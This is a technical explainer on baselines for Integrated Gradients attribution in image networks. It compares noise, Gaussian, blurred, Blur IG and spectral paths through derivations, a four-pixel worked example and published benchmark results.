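To reduce this variation, *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* averages the attributions over many draws, which in effect makes the whole distribution the baseline. The standard deviation of the average is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of draws. With the 500 draws used in the article's figures, it is $0.29/\sqrt{500} \approx 0.013$, small enough to rank pixels 3 and 4 reliably. In a deep network, the gradients also change from draw to draw, so the remaining error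 will differ.

Goh, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding Integrated Gradients with SmoothTaylor for Deep Neural Network Attribution*, used 1,000 ImageNet photographs to measure how averaging over noise baselines affects the roughness of attribution maps. Their roughness score adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels of a map at several scales. On a DenseNet121 network, a zero baseline, which they describe as black, scored 1.52, while a single draw of uniform noise scored 1.62. Averaging over five draws lowered the noise score to 1.52, and averaging over twenty lowered it to 1.39. A user who can use only one baseline will therefore get a smoother map from a fixed colour than from noise.

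A cleaner attribution map is not always more faithful. Sundararajan and colleagues preferred black to noise partly because it gave sharper edges, but *SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) points out that multiplying gradients by pixel values can copy an edge from the photograph into the map, even where the gradients have none. A single noise baseline instead copies its own grain into the map.

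Users should average the signed attributions before taking absolute values. In a linear model, a mid-grey pixel gets a positive attribution from half the draws and a negative one from the other half, and these cancel. Averaging the absolute values instead would give the pixel an attribution equal to a quarter of its weight's magnitude, a meaningless number that hides the cancellation.

### What the average of uniform noise measures

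The average value of the noise is 0.5, so in a linear model the averaged attribution is $w_i(x_i - 0.5)$. For the four pixels this gives $(0.5,\ 0.3,\ 0.4,\ 0.5)$, exactly the map for a mid-grey baseline. Averaging 500 draws in a linear model therefore approximates the map that a single grey image gives directly, and mid-grey pixels again receive almost no attribution, whatever their weights.

A non-linear model breaks the equivalence because the average gradient along the path, $G_i$, depends on the draw. The averaged attribution is then

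$$\mathbb{E}\big[(x_i - x'_i)\,G_i\big] = \big(x_i - \tfrac{1}{2}\big)\,\mathbb{E}[G_i] - \mathrm{Cov}(x'_i,\, G_i).$$

The first term vanishes for a mid-grey pixel, but the covariance can be nonzero. The earlier single-pixel score $f(x) = 1 - |2x - 1|$ shows this at $x = 0.5$. The score has slope 2 along paths from darker draws and slope −2 along paths from lighter ones, so moving towards grey raises the score in both cases. The average attribution is 0.5, compared with 0 from a grey baseline and 1 from averaging black and white.

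Noise also has more contrast than grey, which matters for networks that respond to edges. A minimal edge detector is $f(x) = |x_1 - x_2|$. For a sharp edge, with $x = (0, 1)$, a mid-grey baseline gives each pixel 0.5, which together account for the whole score of 1. Two independent uniform values differ by 1/3 on average, so the noise baseline itself has an average score of 1/3. Each pixel of the edge then gets only 1/3, because the baseline already contains edges. For a flat patch, where the detector's score is 0, the attributions add up to −1/3. Averaging over uniform noise can thus give a clear sky negative attributions for a feature that responds to texture, whereas a grey baseline would not.

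### Gaussian noise centred on the image

Adding Gaussian noise to the image comes from SmoothGrad, Smilkov and colleagues' method, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the input. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses such copies as IG baselines. They fit the two conditions of 2017 poorly, because if the noise is weak, the copy still shows the object and the network may still give it a high score.

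What the averaged map then measures is a matter of derivation, not of experiment. Let $x' = x + \varepsilon$, where each $\varepsilon_i$ is an independent normal variable with mean 0 and standard deviation $\sigma$. The difference from the baseline is $x - x' = -\varepsilon$. A point on the path is $x + t\varepsilon$, with $t$ running from 1 at the baseline to 0 at the image. Averaging over the noise and the path gives

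$$A_i = -\,\mathbb{E}\left[\varepsilon_i\, \frac{\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i}\right],$$

with $t$ uniform between 0 and 1. The formula printed in the article lacks the minus sign, because it defines $\varepsilon$ as $x' - x$ and then substitutes it for $x - x'$. The article plots absolute values, so the slip has no effect on what its readers see. Anyone who coded the printed formula and coloured positive and negative attributions differently would get the colours the wrong way round.

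In a linear model the gradient is the constant $w_i$, so $A_i = -w_i\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i] = 0$ for every pixel of every image. A single draw on the four-pixel example gives the map $(\varepsilon_1,\ \varepsilon_2,\ -\varepsilon_3,\ -\varepsilon_4)$, which does not depend on the photograph.

For a smooth model and small $\sigma$, expand the gradient around the image:

$$\frac{\partial f(x + t\varepsilon)}{\partial x_i} \approx \frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i} + t \sum_j \varepsilon_j\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i\, \partial x_j}.$$

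Multiply this by $-\varepsilon_i$ and average. The first term disappears because $\varepsilon_i$ has mean zero. In the sum only $j = i$ survives, because different pixels have independent noise, and there $\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon_i^2] = \sigma^2$. The average of $t$ is 1/2. So

$$A_i \approx -\frac{\sigma^2}{2}\, \frac{\partial^2 f(x)}{\partial x_i^2}.$$

The attribution measures curvature, or how sharply the score bends as the pixel changes, rather than the pixel's total contribution. It is positive near a peak, where moving the pixel either way tends to lower the score. For $f(x) = 1 - (2x - 1)^2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, the score is 1 with a slope of 0 at $x = 0.5$, and 0.75 with a slope of 2 at $x = 0.25$. The averaged attribution is 0.04 at both points because the curvature is the same. A black baseline would give attributions of 1 and 0.75, respectively.

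Completeness still holds, so the attributions add up to the image's score minus the average score of its noisy copies. That difference is small when the noise is weak, and few users have it in mind when they ask why a network answered "goldfinch".

ReLU networks are linear within small regions of image space, and their slope changes only at the boundaries between regions, so the second derivative is zero almost everywhere. If all the noisy copies stay in the image's own region, the average is exactly zero. With stronger noise, it reflects the changes of slope at the boundaries that the paths cross. Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018) face the same problem when they analyse SmoothGrad in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, and they treat the network as an approximation to a smooth function.

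Sampling error could partly explain why published maps with this baseline show recognisable objects even though the average is so small. For weak noise and $k$ draws, the error at pixel $i$ has a standard deviation of roughly $\sigma\,|\partial f/\partial x_i|/\sqrt{k}$, so it is proportional to the size of the gradient. A plot of absolute values would then look something like the ordinary gradient map with each pixel multiplied by a random number. The effect is strongest with a single draw. Margeloiu and colleagues describe their Gaussian baseline for skin lesions as a sample centred on the photograph, which suggests one draw, and they display absolute values. Their adversarially trained networks produced maps concentrated on the lesion, while standard networks produced noisier ones. Differences in the gradients alone could explain this.

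### Keeping the noise in range

A normal distribution has no limits, so some noisy pixel values will be darker than black or brighter than white. In *Rethinking the Principle of Gradient Smooth Methods in Model Explanation*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2024) drew noisy copies of 1,000 ImageNet images with $\sigma$ set to 20% of the pixel range, as SmoothGrad users often do. About 12.6% of the pixel values fell outside the valid range, and every image had some.

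*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* truncates the distribution, keeping only values in the valid range. This changes the result substantially, because the noise no longer has mean zero at every pixel. A black pixel can only become lighter. For small $\sigma$ it becomes lighter by $0.8\sigma$ on average, so its attribution is about $-0.8\sigma$ times the gradient. That is proportional to $\sigma$ rather than $\sigma^2$ and will usually outweigh the curvature. The averages for the four-pixel model, with brightness from 0 to 1, are:

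| Baseline distribution | Pixel 1 (value 0) | Pixel 2 (value 0.2) | Pixel 3 (value 0.9) | Pixel 4 (value 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, not truncated, any $\sigma$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Gaussian, truncated, $\sigma = 0.2$ | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Gaussian, truncated, $\sigma = 1$ | 0.46 | 0.28 | 0.37 | 0.46 |
| Uniform | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.50 |

All the attribution in the second row comes from pixels with values near the ends of the range. Pixels in the middle get almost none because the noise can either raise or lower their values. The article notes that as $\sigma$ grows, the truncated distribution flattens into uniform noise. With $\sigma = 1$ on a scale from 0 to 1, the two are already hard to tell apart, so comparing "uniform" and "Gaussian" baselines at that setting would show little.

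Clipping is easier to code, but it moves an out-of-range value to the nearest limit instead of redrawing it. With very large $\sigma$, clipping sets every channel to fully on or fully off at random. In a linear model this has the same average as uniform noise, but a deep network may respond to it quite differently.

Zhou and colleagues propose another solution for SmoothGrad: shrink $\sigma$ at each pixel according to its value's distance from the nearer limit. Applying this to an IG baseline would bring back colour blindness, because a fully black channel would get no noise and its baseline value would be black in every draw.

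### SmoothGrad and the Gaussian baseline

SmoothGrad has a variant that multiplies each noisy copy's gradient by the copy's pixel values. *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* compares this variant with IG using a centred Gaussian baseline and calls them quite similar. It names two differences: the multiplier, which matters a great deal, and the points at which each method takes gradients.

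| Method | Multiplier | Gradient taken at | Linear model | Leading term for small $\sigma$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SmoothGrad | none | $x + \varepsilon$ | $w_i$ | $\partial f/\partial x_i$ |
| SmoothGrad × input | $x_i + \varepsilon_i$ | $x + \varepsilon$ | $w_i x_i$ | $x_i\,\partial f/\partial x_i$ |
| IG, Gaussian baseline | $-\varepsilon_i$ | $x + t\varepsilon$ | 0 | $-\tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$ |

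In the multiplier $x_i + \varepsilon_i$, the $x_i$ part gives the pixel value times the smoothed gradient. The $\varepsilon_i$ part gives a curvature term of about $+\sigma^2\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$. This term has the opposite sign to the Gaussian baseline's and is twice as large because SmoothGrad takes all its gradients at the noisy end of the path. The $x_i$ part dominates when the noise is weak, and IG with a Gaussian baseline has no equivalent term.

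On the four pixels, SmoothGrad × input gives $(0,\ -0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$, the same map as IG with a black baseline, whereas the untruncated Gaussian baseline gives four zeros. Like black-baseline IG, SmoothGrad × input is largely blind to black pixels.

### Why SmoothGrad maps look smooth

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses this connection to suggest a possible explanation for how noise affects attribution maps. Neighbouring pixels are so similar that a network given one of them hardly needs the others, so its gradients may highlight a single pixel from a group. Independent noise would break the correlation between neighbours, so the network could no longer rely on one pixel alone and the map would distribute attribution more evenly. This explanation does not depend on the two formulas being close, since SmoothGrad draws independent noise in any case.

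The mechanism works in some small models but not in others. Suppose two neighbouring pixels are always equal in photographs and a network has learned to use only the first, so $f(x) = x_1$. SmoothGrad gives $(1, 0)$ at any noise level, because noise added at explanation time does not change what the network has learned.

Now suppose that either pixel alone is enough, so $f(x) = \max(x_1, x_2)$, and the input is $(0.6, 0.5)$. The plain gradient is again $(1, 0)$. Independent noise with $\sigma = 0.2$ makes the second pixel larger in 36% of draws, so SmoothGrad gives $(0.64, 0.36)$. Adding the same noise to both pixels would leave the result at $(1, 0)$, so in this case the credit spreads because the noise is independent.

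Smilkov and colleagues suggest a different explanation, which does not assume independence. The gradient may fluctuate sharply between images that look identical, and averaging may remove the fluctuations. As evidence, they followed one pixel's gradient between a photograph and a copy with added noise of standard deviation 0.01. The gradient changed a great deal, even though a person could not tell the two images apart and the network classified every image in between correctly.

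If the gradient contains such a fluctuation, for example a ripple $\cos(bx)$, averaging over Gaussian noise multiplies the ripple by $e^{-\sigma^2 b^2/2}$. For $b = 10$ and $\sigma = 0.2$, only 14% of it remains. *On the Complexity-Faithfulness Trade-off of Gradient-Based Explanations* (2025) makes the general point that taking a gradient amplifies a function's fast variations and adding noise suppresses them. "Fast" here refers to how the score changes as the image changes, not to fine detail within the picture.

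Seo and colleagues expand SmoothGrad into the plain gradient plus a series of higher derivatives. They find no smoothing term in this expansion and conclude that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient, but the higher derivatives are the smoothing. For the ripple, the expansion is $\cos(bx)\,(1 - \sigma^2 b^2/2 + \dots)$, and the series in brackets is the expansion of the shrinking factor above. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2024) reach the same conclusion by another route in *Axiomatization of Gradient Smoothing in Neural Networks*, showing that SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of a smoothed version of the network.

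Two observations by Smilkov and colleagues fit the independence conjecture. They found that SmoothGrad helped most when the object stood against a uniform background, where neighbouring pixels are most alike. They also found that training a network with noisy images made its maps cleaner, and that this added to the benefit of SmoothGrad. Noise during training can train a network not to depend on one pixel of a group, which is closer to what the conjecture describes than noise at explanation time is. Neither observation rules out fluctuating gradients, and Smilkov and colleagues mention that noise might affect different textures differently.

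The fluctuation account currently has better support because the fluctuations have been measured directly. A fair test of the conjecture would run SmoothGrad twice with noise of the same strength, using independent noise for each pixel in one run and noise correlated between neighbouring pixels in the other. If independence is responsible, the correlated noise should produce clearly rougher maps.

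A smooth map partly reflects the user's choice of noise level $\sigma$. Smilkov and colleagues recommend 10% to 20% of the pixel range and saw little change beyond 50 samples. However, they judged the maps by eye and found that the best noise level varied between images. Mehrpanah, Englesson and Azizpour (2025) show in *On Spectral Properties of Gradient-based Explanation Methods* that different noise levels can give inconsistent explanations. Ye (2024) reports in *Gaussian Smoothing in Saliency Maps* that stronger smoothing makes maps more stable when the training data change, but less faithful to the original gradient.

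### The outlier objection and SmoothTaylor

Goh and colleagues object to both black and uniform-noise baselines. A black image is a statistical outlier for most pretrained networks, and they argue that uniform noise is "also an unseen outlier", so explanations relative to noise are no more meaningful than those relative to black. They suspect the problem is that IG needs a baseline that suits every input and stays close to the data, since no such image may exist.

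*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* comes closest to a reply when it discusses a similar complaint against ablation tests. It notes that IG evaluates the network on blends of the baseline and the image, which generally lie outside the training distribution too. This is true, but it shows that the objection also applies to other baselines without answering it for noise. Sundararajan and colleagues would probably reject the premise, since their recommended baseline for text is not a valid input either.

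Goh and colleagues' measurements support noise baselines more than their argument does. In their ablation test, where a lower score is better, the zero baseline scored 23.63 on DenseNet121 and a single uniform-noise baseline scored 21.51. Averaging over twenty draws lowered the noise score only to 21.43. The test ranks windows of 15 by 15 pixels, which averages out most of the speckle. It also fills the removed windows with uniform noise, which may favour maps made with a noise baseline.

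Their alternative, SmoothTaylor, avoids strange images by staying close to the photograph. It averages $(x_i - z_i)\,\partial f(z)/\partial x_i$ over points $z$ that are noisy copies of the image. This is IG with a centred Gaussian baseline, except that it takes the gradient only at the noisy copy rather than along the path. The derivation above therefore applies with $t = 1$, and the average is about $-\sigma^2\,\partial^2 f/\partial x_i^2$, which is zero in a linear model. Goh and colleagues choose noisy copies whose scores are close to the image's score, and say that the method loosely satisfies completeness. But completeness would then make the attributions add up to the small difference between those scores, leaving most of the image's score unexplained.

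SmoothTaylor did slightly better than averaged uniform noise in the ablation test, with a best score of 21.13 on DenseNet121 at fixed noise levels. With 100 noisy copies, its score was 21.25 at $\sigma = 0.5$ but worsened to 23.54 at $\sigma = 2$ and 23.45 at $\sigma = 0.0001$. Goh and colleagues say tiny noise does poorly because most copies stay in the region where the network is linear, so there are no different gradients to average. Each attribution is then the plain gradient times an average of random numbers, which makes its sign random. Such a map still scored about the same as IG with a zero baseline (23.63). The test ranks windows by absolute attribution, so the meaningless signs don't affect the score.

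## Blurred baselines

Noise baselines add detail that the photograph never had, while a blurred baseline only takes detail away. It replaces each pixel with a weighted average of the pixels around it:

$$x'_i = \sum_j g_\sigma(i - j)\, x_j ,$$

where $g_\sigma$ is a Gaussian kernel, a bell-shaped set of weights that add up to 1. The operation is called a convolution, and it treats each colour channel separately. The width $\sigma$, in pixels, determines how far the average reaches. About 86% of the weight comes from within $2\sigma$ of the pixel.

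When we use a blurred baseline, we assume that someone without a pixel's information still knows the area's rough colour and layout, but not its fine detail. This is reasonable for a killer whale's back, where a covered pixel is probably as black as its neighbours. But a lightly blurred whale is still recognisable as a whale, so blurring is a much weaker kind of absence than Sundararajan and colleagues asked for in 2017.

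### From deletion to baseline

The idea of a blurred baseline comes from a masking method. In *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, Fong and Vedaldi (2017) optimised a mask to find the smallest part of a photograph whose deletion makes a classifier's score collapse. To replace the masked pixels, they considered an average colour, Gaussian noise, and blur with $\sigma$ up to 10 pixels. Covert and colleagues note that Fong and Vedaldi recommend blur.

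Their general reason for using blur is that a deletion should imitate something that could plausibly happen to a photograph, and an out-of-focus camera produces blur. Their practical reason is that networks respond oddly to some unnatural patterns, and an optimiser that minimises the score will find them. In one example with a constant fill, the mask left a pole intact and produced sharp shapes in the sky instead. Constant colours and noise make such patterns easier to create than blur does because they introduce sharp colour contrasts.

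Blur reduces the problem but does not remove it. When Fong and Vedaldi optimised a mask against all three fills together, the mask still contained swirls around the rim of a cup. They therefore also penalised complicated masks and randomly shifted the image by a few pixels during optimisation.

They never ranked the three fills on a common measure. When they simplified masks learned with blur and applied them to 5,000 ImageNet images, the scores fell quickly with every fill. In another test, which checks whether a map's highest point lies on the labelled object, occlusion with blurred patches succeeded 45.4% of the time and ordinary occlusion 44.5%. The blurred patches were also soft-edged circles, so the small gain may not come from blur.

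*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses the fill as a baseline for IG, crediting Fong and Vedaldi. It adds that the DeepLIFT paper, whose method also explains scores relative to a reference, lists a blurred copy as an option. The argument about artefacts only partly applies to IG. IG does not search for a mask, so no optimiser steers the image towards patterns that fool the network. It also blurs the whole image, which leaves no boundary between deleted and intact areas. However, a blurred photograph still looks more like a photograph than a black rectangle does.

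### Blur on four pixels

A Gaussian kernel is awkward on four pixels, so the example uses a plain three-pixel average and repeats the end pixels beyond the border. For the image $(0,\ 0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$, the first baseline value is $(0 + 0 + 0.2)/3 \approx 0.07$, and the whole baseline is $(0.07,\ 0.37,\ 0.70,\ 0.97)$. The attribution map is

$$(0.07,\quad 0.17,\quad 0.20,\quad 0.03).$$

Pixels 2 and 3, on either side of the jump from dark to bright, together get 79% of the total. All four weights have the same magnitude, and pixels 1 and 4 rank highest with a mid-grey baseline. They rank lowest with the blurred baseline because they resemble their neighbours.

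The attributions add up to only 0.47 because the blurred image still scores 1.23, compared with 1.7 for the original. Its left half is still dark and its right half still bright, and this model responds mostly to that pattern. The map therefore accounts only for what sharpness adds to the score. Scaling the heatmap to its own maximum hides how much of the score is left out, so it helps to report $f(x')$ alongside it.

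### From no blur to a single colour

Repeating the three-pixel average widens the blur and brings it closer to a Gaussian. Away from the borders, $k$ passes produce a blur with a standard deviation of $\sigma = \sqrt{2k/3}$ pixels.

| Passes | $\sigma$ | Baseline's score | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1.70 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.8 | 1.23 | 0.07 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.03 | 0.47 |
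| 2 | 1.2 | 1.01 | 0.17 | 0.18 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.69 |
| 10 | 2.6 | 0.18 | 0.46 | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.41 | 1.52 |
| No limit | ∞ | 0 | 0.525 | 0.325 | 0.375 | 0.475 | 1.70 |

With no blur, the baseline equals the input and the map is empty. As $\sigma$ grows, the map accounts for more of the score and the advantage of the pixels beside the edge disappears. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI*, note that the blurred image converges to its mean value, which is 0.525 here. The baseline is then a single colour again, and IG assigns zero attribution to pixels of that colour. This colour varies between photographs, unlike the average colour of the training set.

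In practice, the limit depends on how the code pads the image beyond its border. If it mirrors the image, a very wide blur approaches the image's mean colour. If it pads with zeros, the blur fades to whatever colour zero represents. If it repeats the border pixels, a single very wide blur approaches the average of the four corners. The padding has little effect on the middle of the image when $\sigma$ is small, but it can tint or darken the whole baseline when $\sigma$ is large.

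### A bias towards edges

*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* warns that the blurred baseline favours high-frequency information, meaning changes over short distances. Pixels that resemble their neighbours may get less attribution, because their baseline values are close to their original values.

The size of this effect follows from the blur kernel. Near a straight, sharp edge between a black area and a white one, the difference $|x_i - x'_i|$ is about half the contrast right beside the edge, 16% of it at a distance of $\sigma$, and 2% at $2\sigma$. At the centre of a black disc of radius $R$ on a white background, the difference is a fraction $e^{-R^2/2\sigma^2}$ of the contrast, which is 61% for $R = \sigma$ but only 1% for $R = 3\sigma$. With $\sigma = 20$, the middle of a black disc 120 pixels across therefore gets almost no attribution unless the gradients there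 are very large.

The blurred baseline therefore only partly solves the problem with the killer whale. The whale's outline and the borders of its white patches get attribution, but most of its back still gets very little, now because it is large and even rather than because it is black. A sky that brightens steadily towards the horizon also gets almost none, because averaging a steady gradient with a symmetric kernel leaves it unchanged.

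Changing the weights in the four-pixel model to $(1,\ 1,\ 1,\ 1)$ makes the score equal to total brightness. The map becomes $(-0.07,\ -0.17,\ 0.20,\ 0.03)$, which adds up to zero, apart from rounding, because this blur preserves total brightness. A network that recognised snow scenes by their brightness would get a similar map, with negative attributions on the dark side of each edge and positive ones on the bright side. The map leaves out overall brightness because the blurred baseline already contains it. Someone who read the map as a full explanation of the score would wrongly conclude that the network relies on edges.

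### Choosing the width

Brocki and Chung (2022), in *Fidelity of Interpretability Methods and Perturbation Artifacts in Neural Networks*, describe the choice of blur width $\sigma$ as a trade-off. A slight blur creates almost no artefacts but removes little information. A wider blur removes more but is more likely to create artefacts, and a very wide one resembles a constant colour. They required accuracy to fall to zero on fully blurred images, and chose $\sigma = 14$ after trying several widths on ImageNet photographs with a ResNet-50. They used blur to replace removed parts of the image in ablation tests, but the same reasoning applies to a baseline.

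*Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines* uses $\sigma = 20$ and calls its settings "somewhat arbitrary". The effect of a given $\sigma$ depends on the size of the image, so a photograph enlarged to twice its width needs twice the $\sigma$ for the same blur. Brocki and Chung's photographs are 224 pixels wide, which makes their $\sigma$ 6% of the width. For the 299-pixel images that Inception V4 normally takes, a $\sigma$ of 20 pixels is 7%.

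A Gaussian blur of width $\sigma$ leaves stripes that repeat every $p$ pixels with a fraction $e^{-2\pi^2\sigma^2/p^2}$ of their contrast. At $\sigma = 14$, stripes that repeat every 29 pixels keep 1% of their contrast, while stripes that repeat every 75 pixels, or a third of the image's width, keep half. A blur of this width therefore removes fur and feathers but leaves a large animal visible as a blob.

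Brocki and Chung's criterion does not guarantee a low score for the correct class, because accuracy is zero whenever another class ranks first, even if the correct class is a close second. A user of IG can instead increase $\sigma$ for each photograph until $f(x')$ is low enough. The maps are then harder to compare because $\sigma$ varies between photographs. A small bird, for example, vanishes at a lower $\sigma$ than one that fills the frame. A fixed $\sigma$ blurs every photograph equally but leaves a different share of each score unexplained.

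### Blur Integrated Gradients

IG with a blurred baseline fades from the blurred copy to the sharp photograph, so all the missing detail returns at the same rate. If the baseline has $\sigma = 20$, then halfway along the path, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels have 50% of their original contrast and stripes that repeat every 100 pixels have 73%. The halfway image looks like a faint sharp photograph laid over a blurred one.

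Blur Integrated Gradients (Blur IG), which Xu introduced in 2020, reduces the blur itself along the path. At $\sigma = 10$, the 4-pixel stripes are still invisible and the 100-pixel stripes have 82% of their contrast. Fong and Vedaldi's partial deletions similarly used a narrower blur for a half-masked pixel.

To compute Blur IG, the user picks a maximum width $\sigma_{\max}$ and makes a series of copies of the photograph, from the most blurred to the sharp original. At each copy, the network supplies the gradient of the score for every pixel. The method multiplies each gradient by the pixel's change in value from this copy to the next sharper one, and adds up the products. If $x^{(\sigma)}$ is the photograph blurred with width $\sigma$, the formula is

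$$\mathrm{BlurIG}_i(x) = \int_{\sigma_{\max}}^{0} \frac{\partial f\big(x^{(\sigma)}\big)}{\partial x_i}\; \frac{\partial x_i^{(\sigma)}}{\partial \sigma}\; d\sigma .$$

Xu writes the path in terms of $\alpha = 2\sigma^2$, which gives the same result. The paper's approximating sum lacks the minus sign needed for a path from blurred to sharp, so code that follows it literally would reverse the sign of every attribution.

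In a linear model the gradient is constant, so each pixel's attribution is its gradient times its total change in value, $x_i - x_i^{(\sigma_{\max})}$. Blur IG then gives the same map as ordinary IG with the most blurred copy as its baseline. If the path in the four-pixel example starts from the three-pixel average, the map is again $(0.07,\ 0.17,\ 0.20,\ 0.03)$. Any difference between the two methods comes from how a network's gradients change between the images along their paths.

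The method still has a starting image, although Xu presents it as removing the need for a baseline and Wang and colleagues agree that it avoids defining one explicitly. By completeness, the attributions add up to $f(x) - f(x^{(\sigma_{\max})})$, and Xu says the maximum blur must be large enough to leave an image without information. Choosing $\sigma_{\max}$ therefore means choosing a baseline, which is usually close to the photograph's mean colour when the blur is very wide.

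Blur IG's path weakens colour blindness. Suppose a pixel has the value 0.5 in both the most blurred copy and the photograph, but reaches 0.8 in between because of a bright neighbour. Ordinary IG gives the pixel zero attribution because its start and end values are equal. If the gradient is 2 while the pixel brightens and −1 while it darkens again, Blur IG gives it $0.3 \times 2 + (-0.3) \times (-1) = 0.9$.

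Unlike ordinary IG, Blur IG also shows the level of detail at which the network recognises something. Summing the attributions over all pixels between two blur widths gives the rise in score as the image sharpens from one to the other. Xu found that most of the rise came between $\sigma = 3$ and $\sigma = 0$ for a "maltese dog" photograph, and between $\sigma = 6$ and $\sigma = 3$ for a "steel arch bridge". Dogs and bridges fill similar parts of their ImageNet photographs, so object size does not explain the difference. Xu suggests that telling dog breeds apart requires finer detail.

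The bias towards edges remains. Gaussian blurring obeys the equation for the spread of heat, so

$$\frac{\partial x^{(\sigma)}}{\partial \sigma} = \sigma\, \nabla^2 x^{(\sigma)},$$

where the Laplacian $\nabla^2$ measures how much a pixel differs from the average of its surroundings. The Laplacian is a standard edge detector. Each step of Blur IG therefore multiplies the gradient by an edge map of the blurred photograph, and an even surface contributes only once the blur is wide enough to reach its borders.

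### Whether blur adds anything to the image

Xu's main argument for Blur IG is that Gaussian blur removes information from an image without adding any. If a perturbation did add information, the change in score would partly reflect something that was never in the photograph. The argument draws on scale-space theory, which studies images at many levels of blur.

Under the theory's causality axiom, a local maximum of brightness must not get brighter as the blur increases, and a local minimum must not get darker. Gaussian blur satisfies this axiom because it follows the heat equation, in which a pixel's brightness changes in proportion to the Laplacian, and the Laplacian cannot be positive at a maximum. Xu cites a theorem that the Gaussian is the only kernel that satisfies this axiom together with symmetry, continuity and consistency across scales. Fading to black breaks the axiom because it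 darkens local minima, although it creates no new ones. Fading to noise creates new maxima and minima, which Xu blames for false highlights around a photographed starfish.

In two dimensions, blur can turn one peak into two, so the guarantee is narrower than "no new structure" suggests. For example, a narrow ridge might climb all the way from a low, broad hill to a higher one, so that only the higher hill is a peak. Blur lowers the narrow ridge faster than the broad hill, which leaves a dip between the hills and makes the low one a separate peak.

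The axiom also applies only to the image, not to how a network interprets it. Xu recorded the last wrong class that a network predicted before the correct one. For lemons on the Blur IG path, this was most often "ping-pong ball". Blur had removed the lemon's texture, and the network apparently treated the smoothness as evidence for another object.

Xu regards such mistakes as a good sign, because a person might make them too. To test this on 50 photographs from each of 100 classes, Xu measured how far the wrong class was from the right one in WordNet, a tree of categories in which two breeds of dog are close together. The average distance was 8.59 steps for Blur IG and 9.17 for IG with a noise baseline. The difference narrowly passed a significance test, but a gap of about half a step is weak evidence that one path is much more natural than the other.

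### The results of 2020

Xu tested how well maps pick out the labelled object in 9,684 ImageNet photographs, using the same test as Kapishnikov and colleagues. Blur IG scored 0.738, slightly higher than averaged black and white baselines at 0.729. XRAI and Grad-CAM, which produce coarser maps, scored higher still, at 0.836 and 0.742. Grad-CAM uses a network's last convolutional layer.

On 141 retinal photographs, Blur IG scored highest on one measure, at 0.831, barely ahead of a black baseline at 0.828. On the F1 score, which balances missed lesion pixels against false alarms, Blur IG reached 0.293, lower than IG with noise baselines at 0.344. Both measures are based on agreement with human annotations, which may not match what the network used.

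Xu provides a better check for one example, a container that the network correctly classified as "eggnog". Only Blur IG highlighted the writing on the packaging, while Grad-CAM and IG with a noise baseline highlighted the top. When Xu gave the network similar containers without the packaging label, it classified them as "water jug", so the label did seem to matter.

A retinal example is harder to interpret. IG with a noise baseline highlighted a bright spot caused by the camera, while Blur IG highlighted the lesions but not the spot. The network may not have used the spot, but Blur IG gives little attribution to an even, bright patch whether or not the network uses it.

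Xu acknowledges that each method has a bias, using a photograph of a baboon as an example. IG with a black baseline emphasises the light areas. With a greyscale copy of the photograph as the baseline, which removes only the colour, IG emphasises the pink face and rump. Blur IG emphasises the shape of the head and limbs. Xu did not test ordinary IG with a blurred baseline, so we cannot tell how much of Blur IG's benefit comes from the path and how much from its starting image.

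### Coarse to fine from a black image

Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*, published in May 2026, also restore broad structure before fine detail, but they start from a black image. For each colour channel, they subtract the baseline from the photograph and apply a singular value decomposition. This writes the difference as a sum of simple patterns, each made from one vertical profile $u_k$ and one horizontal profile $v_k$:

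$$x - x' = \sum_k d_k\, u_k v_k^{\top}, \qquad d_1 \ge d_2 \ge \dots \ge 0 .$$

The number $d_k$ is the strength of a pattern. For any $r$, the $r$ strongest patterns together approximate the difference at least as closely as any other $r$ such patterns. In natural photographs, the strong patterns tend to contain the large shapes and the weak ones texture and noise, though Kim and colleagues stress that this is an empirical tendency.

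The path brings in strong patterns before weak ones. On a path that runs from 0 to 1, pattern $k$ starts to appear at $s_k = (1 - \omega)(1 - d_k/d_1)$ and reaches full strength at $s_k + \omega$. With the default $\omega = 0.4$, the strongest pattern grows over the first 40% of the path, one half as strong grows between 30% and 70%, and the weakest ones grow over the last 40%. With $\omega = 1$, all patterns grow together and the method becomes ordinary IG.

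In a two-by-two image with one black pixel and three white ones, the black pixel stays at 0 all along the straight path from black. On the spectral path it rises to 0.41 and then falls back to 0, because the strongest pattern alone cannot represent a single dark corner. The black pixel can therefore get attribution if the gradient differs between the rise and the fall. The diagonally opposite pixel reaches 1.16, which is brighter than white, and the published algorithm does not clip it.

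In a linear model the rise and fall cancel. Spectral IG from black then gives the four pixels $(0,\ -0.2,\ 0.9,\ 1)$, the same as ordinary IG, because path and baseline are separate choices:

| Method | Starting image | Order in which detail returns | Attribution in a linear model |
|---|---|---|---|
| IG, black baseline | Black | All at the same rate | $w_i x_i$ |
| IG, blurred baseline | Blurred copy | All at the same rate | $w_i(x_i - x_i^{(\sigma)})$ |
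| Blur IG | Most blurred copy | Coarse before fine | $w_i(x_i - x_i^{(\sigma_{\max})})$ |
| Spectral IG | Black by default | Strong patterns before weak | $w_i x_i$ |

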